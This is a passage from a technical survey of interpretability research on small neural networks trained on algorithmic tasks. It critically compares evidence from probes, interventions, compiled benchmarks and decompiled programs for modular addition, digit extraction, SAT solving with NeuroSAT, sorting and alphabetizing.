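where the spread is the standard deviation. It is near 0 if the score depends only on the difference between the inputs, as in a Pizza. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85. An ideal Clock gives every right answer the same score, which would make this ratio 0/0. A real Clock network gets a high value only because its scores vary in ways the formula doesn't predict, so the measure is better at recognising a Pizza than a Clock.

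Zhong and colleagues then moved gradually between the two designs. They replaced each attention matrix $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. They call $\alpha$ the attention rate. At $\alpha=1$ the transformer has normal attention, and at $\alpha=0$ its attention is constant. Networks trained at low rates mostly came out as Pizzas and those at high rates as Clocks, with a fairly sharp change in between. The wider the network, the higher the rate at which the change occurred. Width thus affects which method a network learns here too, as embedding dimension did for the two sorting solutions of Gatmiry and colleagues. The researchers suggest that widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

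These plots include only the networks whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles, which were 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The other networks also added correctly, some of them with embeddings arranged along a line or a more complicated curve, but the researchers did not work out how. Clock and Pizza are therefore the two best-understood solutions, but they are not a complete list.

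### One algorithm in two forms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two types of network actually use the same algorithm. They trained hundreds of networks, grouped the neurons in each by frequency, and studied each group as a whole. Just before the first non-linear step, they say, a neuron's value is close to

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b+\phi_R)$$

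where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two inputs on that group's circle, and $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are shifts that belong to the neuron. If the two shifts are equal, this becomes

$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

Every neuron in the group then depends only on the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. Across all pairs of inputs, these midpoints fill a disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the group keeps the two coordinates of each input separately, and these four numbers form a torus, the surface of a ring. The researchers regard the disc and the torus as forms of one representation because the disc is a flattened torus.

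The disc appeared in networks with constant attention and in networks with normal attention, including the Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. That network's values filled a disc, although a Clock's should lie on a circle. Its neurons also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which was supposed to be a sign of a Pizza. The torus appeared in a design without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

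The mathematical part of the argument can't rule out the Clock by itself, because it assumes that each neuron adds something that depends on $a$ to something that depends on $b$, while a Clock would multiply them. Ruling out the Clock therefore depends on how well this assumption fits trained networks. It seems to fit most neurons well, but in networks with normal attention, the researchers also found a few neurons that respond directly to the sum $a+b$. They conclude that attention does some multiplication in these networks, but only weakly.

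The two types of network also still behave differently. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the distributions of several measures across networks. For the positions where neurons respond most strongly, the distributions with constant and normal attention were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and each was 0.17 to 0.21 away from the design that keeps the inputs side by side. But for gradient symmetricity, the distributions with constant and normal attention were 0.78 apart, which the researchers call a very strong difference. Neither measure from Zhong and colleagues separated the two groups without exceptions.

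In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks without attention to add modulo 31. These networks did not learn the Pizza (their distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990), so a lack of attention is not enough to produce it. But they received the two inputs side by side, whereas constant attention averages them. The Pizza therefore probably comes from the averaging, which discards everything except the midpoint before the network can do anything non-linear.

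Sager and colleagues also found that the two formulas overlap heavily. The waves that make up the Clock formula still explained 81 per cent of the variation in artificial scores made with the Pizza formula. Zhong and colleagues report that the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variation in their Pizza network's scores, but given this overlap, that isn't a sign that the network was partly a Clock. The 99 per cent for the Pizza formula is much better evidence, because it comes from comparing the two formulas.

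Whether the two networks share an algorithm depends partly on how many intermediate steps the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a coarse version that fits both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, under which the remainders on division by 3 and 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. For example, 7 is the only number in that range that leaves remainders of 1 and 2. In the networks, each frequency acts like a divisor. A wave with frequency 15 on a clock of 59 repeats about every four numbers, so it narrows the answer to numbers roughly four apart, and waves with other frequencies narrow it further.

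At that level the two networks agree, but they differ in finer detail. A network that keeps only the midpoint has lost information that a network with a torus or a Clock still has, and it makes mistakes on different sums. The reply is convincing about the published Clock network, which seems to do much less multiplication in its attention layer than Zhong and colleagues thought, but it doesn't show that the attention rate makes no difference to how networks add. One could test this more directly by taking networks trained with normal attention, replacing their attention with its average, and checking which can still add.

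The networks of Sager and colleagues also show a problem with using transfer learning as a test, because networks with the same algorithm can learn a new task at very different speeds. The researchers changed how strongly training adjusted each neuron, so that the same wave-based algorithm occupied either about 154 or about 254 of a layer's 256 neurons. The networks with the smaller circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely because they had unused neurons available. Morrison and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing two new tasks within one network, but spare neurons could still help more with one task than with the other.

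### Candidate steps written down in advance

The Pizza algorithm was a surprise that researchers had to describe after finding it. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat instead started from a formula and tested whether a network follows its steps. The task is to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, counted from 0 on the right, the answer is

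$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod" means the remainder after division. For $N=700$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, we get $700/16 = 43.75$, which rounds down to 43, and 43 leaves a remainder of 11. The candidate intermediate concepts are $B^D$, the quotient, and the rounded quotient.

The researchers trained ten-layer transformers from three seeds, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks got 99.83 per cent of answers right on number-base combinations held out of training. Linear probes found all the candidate concepts. At the $D$ token, they decoded $B^D$ with an R² of 1.00 and both quotients with an R² of 0.96. A linear model given only the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotients. Many readers would conclude from these results that the network works through the formula, even allowing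 for the high scores of untrained networks.

To find out what the network uses, Darade and Thorat first blocked the output positions from attending to the position of $D$. Accuracy was still 99.75 per cent when they blocked layers 4 to 9, counting from 0, but fell to 35 per cent when they blocked layers 1 to 9. So the output depended mostly on information from this position in very early layers, although the probes found the quotients most clearly at layer 2.

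They then replaced what the output read from this position with the corresponding values from a run on a different problem. Suppose the original problem is $N=700$, $B=16$, $D=1$, with the answer 11, and the other differs only in having $N=100$, with the answer 6. If the output read a quotient from this position, the replacement should change the answer. The replacement never changed the answer when the two problems differed only in $N$ or only in $B$. When they differed only in $D$, the network gave the other problem's answer in 99.84 per cent of cases. So the output reads $D$ from this position and nothing else that affects the answer. It can't be reading $B^D$, even though the probe decoded that value perfectly, because $B^D$ changes with $B$.

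The researchers also searched for the attention links that the networks need, with similar results. The networks still got 93.4 per cent of answers right with about a fifth of the links, and information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output through mostly separate routes in the links that remained. The researchers did not work out how the output positions combine the three, and they acknowledge that the networks might still divide and take remainders there.

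It might also use different steps. The same digit results from taking the remainder first:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N \bmod B^{D+1}}{B^D} \right\rfloor$$

In the example, 700 leaves a remainder of 188 when divided by 256, and $188/16 = 11.75$, which rounds down to 11. The researchers probed only for the steps of the first formula. The replacement experiment is more general because it rules out the possibility that the output uses any quantity from the position of $D$ that depends on $N$ or $B$, whichever formula it comes from.

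### Networks with a known algorithm

In all these studies, the researchers had no independent way to check which algorithm a trained network uses, so when two tests disagree, it is hard to know which one is wrong. One solution is to build a network from a known program. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, does this for transformers. It translates programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. For example, a program might sort a list by counting how many elements are smaller than each one and using that count as the element's new position. The compiled network then represents each element's rank, an intermediate concept, at a known location.

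Compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones, so a method could work on them and fail on ordinary networks. InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, reduces this problem by training new networks to match compiled ones. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) explains that this training aligns the new network's components with the steps of the program and penalises any contribution from components that should have no role. The resulting weights are close to those of naturally trained transformers. The same paper adds descriptions of what each component does, for 84 networks with 163 components, and uses them to test whether language models can explain circuits correctly.

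Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested faithfulness, a common score for circuits, on ten InterpBench networks. Faithfulness measures how little a network's output changes when everything outside a proposed circuit is replaced. The researchers swapped some parts of each known circuit for others to make many candidates of equal size. They checked how often the score was higher for the circuit that reproduced the network's answers less well on new inputs. The table gives the range across the ten networks.

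| What replaces the rest of the network | Wrong preference, known circuit against a candidate | Wrong preference, two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Values from another input | 0–9.3% | 0.7–16.3% |
| Average values | 0–15.6% | 1.1–21.6% |
| Zeros | 0–77.2% | 8.4–70.2% |

Replacement with zeros was by far the least reliable. On one network, it scored a worse circuit above the known one in 72 per cent of comparisons, and those worse circuits agreed with the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. As with ablation, the likely cause is unfamiliar input, so a circuit's score depends partly on whether it happens to tolerate such input. Restoring some of the network's original signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors that the researchers selected from their experiments.

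The comparison slightly favours the first row, because Geng and colleagues also used values from other inputs when they measured which circuit reproduced the answers better. But that measure is a reasonable standard, because the known circuits agreed with the full networks on at least 97.3 per cent of answers when tested this way.

Benchmarks of this kind could also test the methods that give conflicting results on 2x+2. Researchers could write two sorting programs, one that counts smaller elements and one that repeatedly finds the successor, and train a separate network to match each program. They would then know which intermediate concepts each network has, and could check whether probes, RSA and learning speed distinguish the two networks.

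## Turning the concepts found in a network into a working program

Researchers build benchmarks of compiled networks by turning programs into networks. They can also do the reverse and write a program from what they find in a trained network. This tests an interpretation more strictly than probing does, because a program that lacks a necessary step gives wrong answers. Researchers have tried it with a network that solves logic formulas and with small transformers, including some that sort.

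### Satisfiability and WalkSAT

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Solvers usually work on a list of clauses, such as

$$(\bar x \lor \bar y \lor \bar z)\ \land\ (x \lor \bar y \lor \bar z)\ \land\ (x \lor y \lor \bar z)$$

The bar means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A literal is a variable or its negation, and every clause needs at least one true literal. If all three variables are true, the first clause fails. Making y false satisfies all three clauses.

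WalkSAT, a method from the 1990s, starts from a random assignment. It picks an unsatisfied clause at random, flips one of its variables, and repeats until it finds a solution or runs out of time. If x, y and z are all true in the example, it has to repair the first clause. Flipping x would break the second clause, because x is its only true literal. In the usual terminology, x supports that clause. Flipping y or z would break nothing, since neither supports a clause. A variable's support is the number of clauses that flipping it would break, and some versions of WalkSAT prefer the variable with the least support.

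### NeuroSAT

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a graph neural network called NeuroSAT. Each literal and clause has an embedding of 128 numbers. In each iteration, clauses receive messages from their literals, and literals receive messages from their clauses and their negations. After 26 iterations, the network computes a score from each literal's embedding and averages the scores to predict whether the formula is satisfiable.

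The training data labelled each formula only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The formulas had 10 to 40 variables and came in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differed only in whether a single literal was negated. On new formulas with 40 variables, the network was right 85 per cent of the time. Of the satisfiable formulas, it recognised 73 per cent, and the researchers could read a solution from the embeddings for 70 per cent. They did this by splitting the literals into two clusters and trying each cluster in turn as the true one.

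This result avoids the main problem with probes. The clustering has no access to the clauses, and two random guesses would practically never satisfy almost 200 of them, so the network must have found the solution. The two clusters separated only when the verdict changed to "satisfiable". This suggests that the verdict depends on finding a solution, although Selsam and colleagues did not alter the embeddings to check.

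When every unsatisfiable formula in the training data contained one of three small contradictions, a network of the same design learned to recognise those contradictions instead of searching for solutions.

### Five human concepts in the embeddings

In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) searched NeuroSAT for concepts that people had used to design SAT solvers. They ran the trained network for 500 iterations on formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables and three literals per clause. Principal component analysis showed that about 90 per cent of the variation in the embeddings lay along one direction and about 8 per cent along a second. The table gives the results for dense random formulas, which have 3.75 to 4.25 clauses per variable. Above about 4.26, large random formulas are almost never satisfiable.

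| Concept | Where it appears | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment: the current value of each variable | sign of the first component | a variable and its negation get the same value in 3.2% of cases |
| Support | size of the first component | 76–92% of variables lie in the range for their support |
| Majority vote: the value that makes more of a variable's literals true | sign of the first component after one iteration | no differences |
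| Appearance count: how often a variable occurs | curves formed by both components | 49–83% of variables lie closest to the right curve |
| Backbone: variables with the same value in every solution | size of the first component | judged mainly from plots |

The finding about the assignment is the clearest, since random signs would produce contradictions half the time. The support figures are harder to interpret because their ranges overlap. For example, a first component of 2.7 lies in the ranges for supports of 1, 2 and 3. Shoham and colleagues conclude that the network distinguishes high from low support but not the exact numbers, which seems right.

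The perfect score for majority vote is less impressive than it looks because it follows almost entirely from the network's design. All literals start with the same embedding, and so do all clauses. In the first iteration, every clause receives three identical messages, so the clauses stay identical. Each literal then receives the same message once for every clause that contains it. After one iteration, two literals can therefore differ only if they occur a different number of times. Training only has to make the first component rise with the number of occurrences. In an untrained network, that component might well rise or fall with the number too, but the researchers did not test one.

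The evidence that the network encodes the backbone also has a simpler explanation. In the three-clause example, z is false in four solutions and true in one, so it is not in the backbone. Adding the clause $(\bar x \lor y \lor \bar z)$ would remove the one solution where z is true and put z in the backbone. The researchers took formulas with 1,000 variables and about 15,000 clauses, and added one clause that contradicted three backbone variables. Their embeddings moved to the region for zero support. When the added clause instead contradicted three variables outside the backbone, the embeddings did not move there. But in the first case no solution exists, so any search would get stuck on the new clause and keep trying to change its variables, even if it had no representation of the backbone.

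When NeuroSAT solved a formula, the embeddings of backbone variables were never in the zero-support region. This follows from the concept of support. If a backbone variable supported no clause, flipping it would give a second solution, but a backbone variable must have the same value in every solution.

### Rewriting, simplifying and borrowing

Shoham and colleagues then summarised NeuroSAT as a textbook algorithm. It starts from the majority vote, computes every variable's support during the first 30 iterations, and then flips one variable per iteration, usually one with low support. The flipping stage resembles WalkSAT.

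The researchers describe the algorithm as the guiding principles of the network, not an exact copy, and they report no comparison between its answers and the network's. The algorithm leaves out a lot. During the first 30 iterations, NeuroSAT also flips tens of variables at a time and gets closer to a solution, and the researchers make no claim about how it chooses them. Taken literally, the algorithm also has no stopping rule, so it could find a solution and then move away from it. The algorithm is therefore a hypothesis about the network that still needs testing.

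They also simplified the network itself. The first version replaced the network's memory units with a much simpler recurrent layer and learned from the original yes-or-no answers. A second version, DetangledNeuroSAT, had 91 per cent fewer weights and could not learn from those answers, so it learned to reproduce a compressed form of NeuroSAT's embeddings. The paper's text describes the accuracy of both versions as identical to the original's, but the figures in its appendix show clear losses on the harder formulas.

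| Clauses per variable | NeuroSAT | Simpler recurrent layer | DetangledNeuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| 4.0 | 67% | 70% | 45% |
| 4.1 | 48% | 32% | 32% |
| 4.2 | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| 4.25 | 43% | 26% | 16% |

NeuroSAT's rate rises from 48 to 58 per cent between 4.1 and 4.2, although the formulas should get harder. Small differences in this table therefore mean little, but the losses of DetangledNeuroSAT are too large and consistent to dismiss.

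The researchers present this version as evidence that the concepts can be taught. But it learned from embeddings of 64 numbers each, which may contain much more than the five concepts. Its partial success shows that the embeddings are useful for solving SAT, but not which part of them matters. The recurrent version is better evidence that the concepts are not specific to one design, because it developed them without copying NeuroSAT.

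The researchers changed WalkSAT's flipping rule. In an unsatisfied clause, their version, SupportSAT-01, flips a variable with a support of 0 two thirds of the time and one with a support of 1 otherwise. It converged about 1.5 times faster than WalkSAT on average over 40 formulas with 1,500 variables and 4.1 clauses per variable. The researchers tuned WalkSAT's setting first, which makes the comparison fairer. But they had measured NeuroSAT's flips on formulas of the same size and density, so the gain may be smaller on other formulas.

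The speed of SupportSAT-01 shows that support is useful for solving SAT, but not that NeuroSAT uses support, because SupportSAT-01 would be just as fast if NeuroSAT had never existed. More generally, improving a handwritten program with a concept doesn't show that a network uses that concept.

The evidence that NeuroSAT uses support comes from observing its runs. After the early iterations, it changes only literals whose first component is close to zero, where support is low. The embeddings also matched the true support less well in runs that failed. For a support of 2, for example, agreement was 84 per cent in successful runs, 70 per cent in failed runs that ended close to a solution, and 54 per cent in failed runs that ended far from one. One would expect both findings if the network uses support, but neither establishes that it does. The sign of the first component is the assignment, so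 a literal close to zero can change sign easily whatever its distance from zero represents. A poor match with support could also result from a failing search rather than cause it.

The clause embeddings would allow a better test. When a clause has exactly one true literal, its embedding lies on the positive side of the first component in 89 per cent of cases. An experimenter could move that embedding to the negative side without changing the formula. If the network uses support, it should then be more likely to flip the variable that supports the clause.

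### Translating transformers into RASP

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) derives the program from the network's weights. RASP is the language that the Tracr compiler translates into transformers. A RASP program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. A "select" operation compares pairs of positions and determines how much each one reads from the others, as attention scores do. An "aggregate" operation combines what each position reads, and an element-wise operation transforms the result at each position, as an MLP does. Compiled RASP programs use all-or-nothing attention, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), but Huang and colleagues kept the softmax so that their version of RASP could represent ordinary trained transformers.

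The translation begins with a program that does exactly what the network does, provided that a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalization. This program has a separate variable for every path through the network, so it can be very long. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then replace every part that the output doesn't need with a constant, and try to replace the remaining tables of weights with simple operations such as "same token" or "previous position". The program for the most frequent symbol shrank to three lines, which count how often each symbol occurs and output the one with the highest count.

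Huang and colleagues check a program by measuring its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counts. They require 90 per cent, which is strict for long outputs. If errors were independent, a program outputting a list of 100 numbers and an end marker would have to match the network on about 99.9 per cent of individual predictions to reach that threshold.

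The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting, at least one network handled the longer inputs, and the method produced a program. The method failed on copying strings with repeated symbols, on parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s) and on binary addition, where no network generalized. The failure on addition is weak evidence about how networks add, because even the best network got only 50 per cent of sums right at the training lengths.

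For each of the eight successful tasks, the researchers also trained ten networks from different seeds.

| Task | Generalized to long inputs | Translated into a program | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More frequent of two symbols | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| The same for three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
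| Copying, no symbol repeated | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no pair of neighbours repeated | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse, no symbol repeated | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that networks which generalize often implement short programs. The table mostly supports this, with exceptions in both directions. They also trained networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow fixed rules. Fourteen of these networks generalized, but the method worked on only nine of those. It succeeded for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for 3, where it could not replace layer normalization. Depth 3 alone seems unlikely to require a complicated algorithm, so this failure probably reflects a limit of the method.

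### The program for sorting

The sorting network had one layer and one attention head, and sorted lists of distinct numbers from a vocabulary of 150. Its program selects the successor the same way the one-layer networks of McDougall and of Urdshals and Urdshals do. An element-wise operation then picks the number with the largest share of attention as the program's output.

The program also has a step for ending the list. After the largest number, no candidate stands out, so attention spreads over many tokens. The element-wise operation turns this pattern into the end marker. A researcher who probed only for the successor could easily miss this step.

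Both main operations in the program are still learned. The researchers interpreted the selection by examining a table of weights, and the element-wise operation by examining examples of its inputs and outputs. Across all their published programs, simple operations replaced only 34 per cent of the selections and 19 per cent of the MLP operations, so even a short program can contain a step that someone has to interpret.

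### When a matching program is evidence

A program has to connect its concepts all the way from input to output, whereas a probe tests one concept at a time. The pruning also removes quantities that the output doesn't need, even if a probe could decode them perfectly. Shoham and colleagues measured the five SAT concepts separately, a weakness that this approach addresses.

But matching outputs can't show that a program follows the same steps as the network. The sorting network correctly sorted 97.8 per cent of lists of up to 50 numbers and all the longer test lists. Bubble sort would therefore match its output on at least 97.8 per cent of lists, well above the threshold, although the network does nothing like bubble sort. The better evidence for the successor program is that its selection table comes from the network's attention weights.

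The program's connection to the original network weakens as the program gets simpler. Huang and colleagues train the constants that replace removed parts, refit the MLPs when they split them, and adjust the remaining tables to make them sparser. They check each change by its effect on the output, so the final program could compute the same answers somewhat differently from the network. Pruning the same network repeatedly doesn't always give the same program. In 10 of 21 networks, every sufficiently accurate run produced the published program, and in 17, every pruned structure either contained the published one or was contained in it.

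Programs written by people start with a weaker connection to the network. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that when the inventors of RASP compared their programs' attention patterns with those of trained transformers, the pattern for reversing a string matched only partly.

Comparing the program with the network on the network's mistakes is a stricter test, because any correct program would match the network's right answers, but one that works differently is unlikely to make the same mistakes. For sorting, one could measure the match only on lists that the network gets wrong. NeuroSAT fails on more than half of the formulas with 4.25 clauses per variable, so one could also check whether its textbook version fails on the same formulas and leaves the same clauses unsatisfied.

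## What a clear goal allows one to credit to architecture

Sorting, modular addition and satisfiability all have answers that a short program can check. Bhalla and colleagues think that because sorting has "no ambiguity in goal definition or reward signals", they can attribute an agent's behaviour to its architecture with more confidence than in a real-world task. A network's architecture is its design, including the number of layers and heads and the width of the embeddings, but not the data, the training method or the seed.

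### The argument from unambiguous goals

Written out with its unstated steps, the argument is:

1. A trained network's behaviour can come from its architecture or from ambiguity and noise in its goal.
2. Sorting has a goal and a reward without ambiguity or noise.
3. Ambiguity and noise therefore can't explain how a sorting network behaves.
4. No other explanation competes seriously with architecture.
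5. Researchers can therefore credit the behaviour to architecture with more confidence.

A clear goal rules out some explanations for a network's behavior. Suppose a network learns to write summaries from the ratings of two people, one of whom likes short summaries and the other long ones. If its summaries vary in length, the cause may be the raters' disagreement rather than the network. Sorting has no such raters. Because a list is either in order or not, a network also can't earn the reward with an answer the researchers didn't want. And since the true order is known, nobody can dispute whether a swap was a mistake.

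The weak point in the argument is the claim that architecture has no competing explanations. Bhalla and colleagues contrast it only with noise in the environment, but the data, the training method and the seed are also possible causes. They conclude only that a clear goal allows more confidence in crediting architecture, which may well be true. Suppose someone thinks that a behaviour has a single cause, and gives an unclear goal a probability of 40 per cent and architecture, data and seed 20 per cent each. Ruling out the unclear goal raises architecture to 33 per cent, but the cause is still twice as likely to be something else.

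The researchers chose reinforcement learning partly because they expect it to produce internal states that match the structure of the environment. If they are right, the ordered attention scores are partly due to reinforcement learning. All their agents were trained this way, so the experiments can't separate its effect from that of the architecture.

An unambiguous reward can also give noisy feedback. An agent judges a swap partly by what happens afterwards, which depends on its own random choices. The same correct swap may come just before the list is sorted, or before hundreds of wasted moves. This may be why agents with the same goal ended up so different. Among those with an embedding dimension above 16, 99.2 per cent reached perfect accuracy on lists of six, but only 37.4 per cent did on lists of eight. The other length-8 agents often got stuck far below perfect accuracy. Longer training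 raised average accuracy on lists of eight from 74.3 per cent after 2 million swaps to 90.7 per cent after 10 million.

The finding about width has better support, because Bhalla and colleagues compared many agents of different widths under otherwise similar conditions. This comparison would support the finding even if the reward were noisy, as long as the noise was the same at every width and there were enough agents to average it out. The clear goal mainly reduces the number of agents needed.

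### What the goal leaves open

A clear goal fixes the correct output for every training input, but not the steps towards it, and often not the choice between equally good moves. There are 132 ways to sort (3,2,6,1,5,4) in seven swaps of neighbouring elements, and 292,864 ways to sort the reversed list (6,5,4,3,2,1) in 15 swaps. For each list, all of these ways earn the same reward.

Nor does a clear goal settle what a network does with longer lists, because training never tests the network on them.

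The table shows how much can change while the goal remains equally clear.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | embedding dimension, from about 6 to 30 | agreement of attention scores with the true order rose to 87%, while accuracy stayed near 100% |
| Urdshals and Urdshals | mean gap in the training lists, from 4.7 to 2.2 | the heads changed from splitting the vocabulary to copy-suppression |
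| Gatmiry and colleagues | initialization scale of the second layer, from 0.010 to 0.013 | the share of two-stage networks rose from 26% to 100% |
| Mylonas and Spyropoulos | whether the virtual node had its own training target | correctly sorted lists rose from 0% to 100% |

Only the first row involves a change of architecture. Gatmiry and colleagues' results are the most direct evidence against crediting architecture by default. At equal initialization scales, the seed alone determined which solution a network learned. When the researchers changed the scale of both layers together, very small starting weights gave roughly equal numbers of each solution, and very large ones gave almost only single-stage networks. Intermediate scales favoured one solution or the other without a clear pattern.

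Mylonas and Spyropoulos warn against crediting their success to the network's discrete states alone. Their comparison shows that this architecture needed the extra training target, but not whether the target would have been enough without the discrete states. To find out, they would also have to train a network with the same target that carries continuous states from step to step.

Some results do look like effects of architecture. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 20 one-layer networks with two heads, either of which was large enough to sort alone. Every network lost most of its accuracy when the researchers removed even the less important head. All 20 therefore used their spare head, whereas whether a network uses a spare layer depends on the seed. In two-layer networks, a second head also helped with longer lists at every width and initialization scale the researchers tried. Crediting the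 heads is justified because the result held while other things changed. However, with four or eight heads per layer, the researchers more often found heads they could remove without loss.

### Why the two results about width do not conflict

Greater width brought the attention scores of Bhalla and colleagues' agents closer to the true order, but it pushed Gatmiry and colleagues' networks towards the solution that fails on longer lists.

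But Bhalla and colleagues measured how well one row of scores matches a human concept on lists of the training length, while Gatmiry and colleagues tested whether a network needs its second attention layer and how well it does on longer lists. A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, its scores might put numbers with typical gaps in perfect order but fail to separate the consecutive integers in longer lists.

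"Wide" also refers to different ranges in the two studies. Bhalla and colleagues used between 2 and 128 dimensions for lists of six tokens, or between 0.33 and 21 dimensions per token. Their measures levelled off at about 5 dimensions per token. Gatmiry and colleagues used between 32 and 80 dimensions for 256 numbers, or between 0.13 and 0.31 dimensions per number. By this rough measure of crowding, their widest network was more crowded than the narrowest agent Bhalla and colleagues trained on lists of six. The effect of width could well differ between these ranges.

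Applying both measures to the same networks would settle the matter. One could check how often the attention scores in Gatmiry and colleagues' networks correctly rank the candidates for the next number, at each width and at lengths 16 and 128. If the wider networks did better at 16 and worse at 128, both results would hold.

### Four architectures that alphabetize letters

Width is only one part of an architecture. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) compared four whole architectures on the same tasks, with ten seeds for each combination of architecture and task. In each network, an encoder turned a list of one to six letters into one or more vectors, and a decoder produced the output from them.

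One design was a multilayer perceptron, which processes the whole list at once. Another was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads one token at a time and updates a single vector, its hidden state. The other two were transformers. The ordinary one has an encoder that produces one vector per letter. In the "bottleneck" one, the decoder can use only the vector at the first position, so that vector has to hold the whole list.

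To find out what the vectors encode, the researchers used a method called DISCOVER. It describes a list as a set of fillers, here the letters, each with a role, such as "first". Every filler has a vector $f_i$ and every role a vector $r_i$. The method approximates the network's encoding by

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and $W$ and $b$ adjust the result to the network's own format. As a tiny example, let A, B and C be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be (1,0) and (0,1). Then CA becomes (3,1) and AC becomes (1,3). If both positions have the same role, with the value 1, CA and AC both become 4 and their order is lost.

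The researchers have to propose the roles themselves. For the list D, A, C, the proposals were as follows.

| Role scheme | D | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third |
| Right to left | third from the end | second from the end | last |
| Bidirectional | first of three | second of three | third of three |
| Wickelroles | between the start and A | between D and C | between A and the end |
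| Bag of words | present | present | present |
| Alphabetical | rank 3 | rank 1 | rank 2 |

For each scheme, training adjusts all the vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring $E$ as close as possible to the network's real encodings. The researchers then give $E$ to the network's decoder in place of the real encoding. The approximation accuracy is the share of new lists for which the decoder still produces the whole correct output. This method combines the reversed probe that Ivanova and colleagues recommend with an intervention, because the decoder must produce its output from the approximation.

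On copying, reversing and interleaving letters, where the input order matters, bidirectional roles worked for all four architectures. Their average approximation accuracy was above 99 per cent in every case except the bottleneck transformer on reversing, where it was 97.3 per cent. Bag-of-words roles always did badly. Left-to-right roles generally fitted the copying networks better, and right-to-left roles generally fitted the reversing networks better, so the task had a fairly regular influence on what the networks encoded.

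Alphabetizing is different because the input order doesn't affect the answer. An encoder can record only which letters are present, and the decoder can sort them. On this task, bag-of-words roles fitted all four architectures reasonably well, but the best scheme differed between architectures.

| Architecture | Lists alphabetized correctly | Best role scheme | Approximation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
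| Multilayer perceptron | 97.3% | alphabetical | 97.9% |
| GRU | over 99% | Wickelroles | 93.5% |
| Transformer | over 99% | alphabetical | 87.1% |
| Bottleneck transformer | over 99% | Wickelroles | 97.9% |

In the alphabetical scheme, an element's role is its rank, so the results for the perceptron and the ordinary transformer suggest that rank is part of their encodings. But a scheme with more roles can match bag of words by making all its role vectors equal, so only its advantage over bag of words counts as evidence. The wickelrole scheme has 729 possible roles, while the bidirectional scheme has 21. The extra roles didn't help on the other tasks, but on alphabetizing, wickelroles might fit best partly because they capture irregularities in the encodings that have little to do with neighbouring letters. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the networks follow a combined scheme or only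 roughly follow any scheme.

Bidirectional roles also did better than bag of words for most of the architectures. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the encodings retain some of the input order, although it is irrelevant to the goal. But part of the advantage could come from list length, which a role like "first of three" also reveals.

Approximation accuracy is limited as a measure because it counts correct outputs rather than agreement with the network. The perceptron's decoder was right slightly more often with the approximate encodings than with the real ones, so the approximation must have failed to reproduce some of the network's mistakes.

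The task and the letters were the same throughout, and the averages cover ten seeds, which is better evidence than a clear goal alone provides. But two other differences make it hard to credit the scores in the table to architecture alone. The perceptron had 128 hidden units on this task because it did poorly with 64, the size used for the others. DISCOVER also approximated a single vector for three of the architectures but one vector per letter for the ordinary transformer, treating each as a single letter with a single role. The transformer's low score may mean only that its vectors hold more than one letter and one role each.

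### Counting with and without a running total

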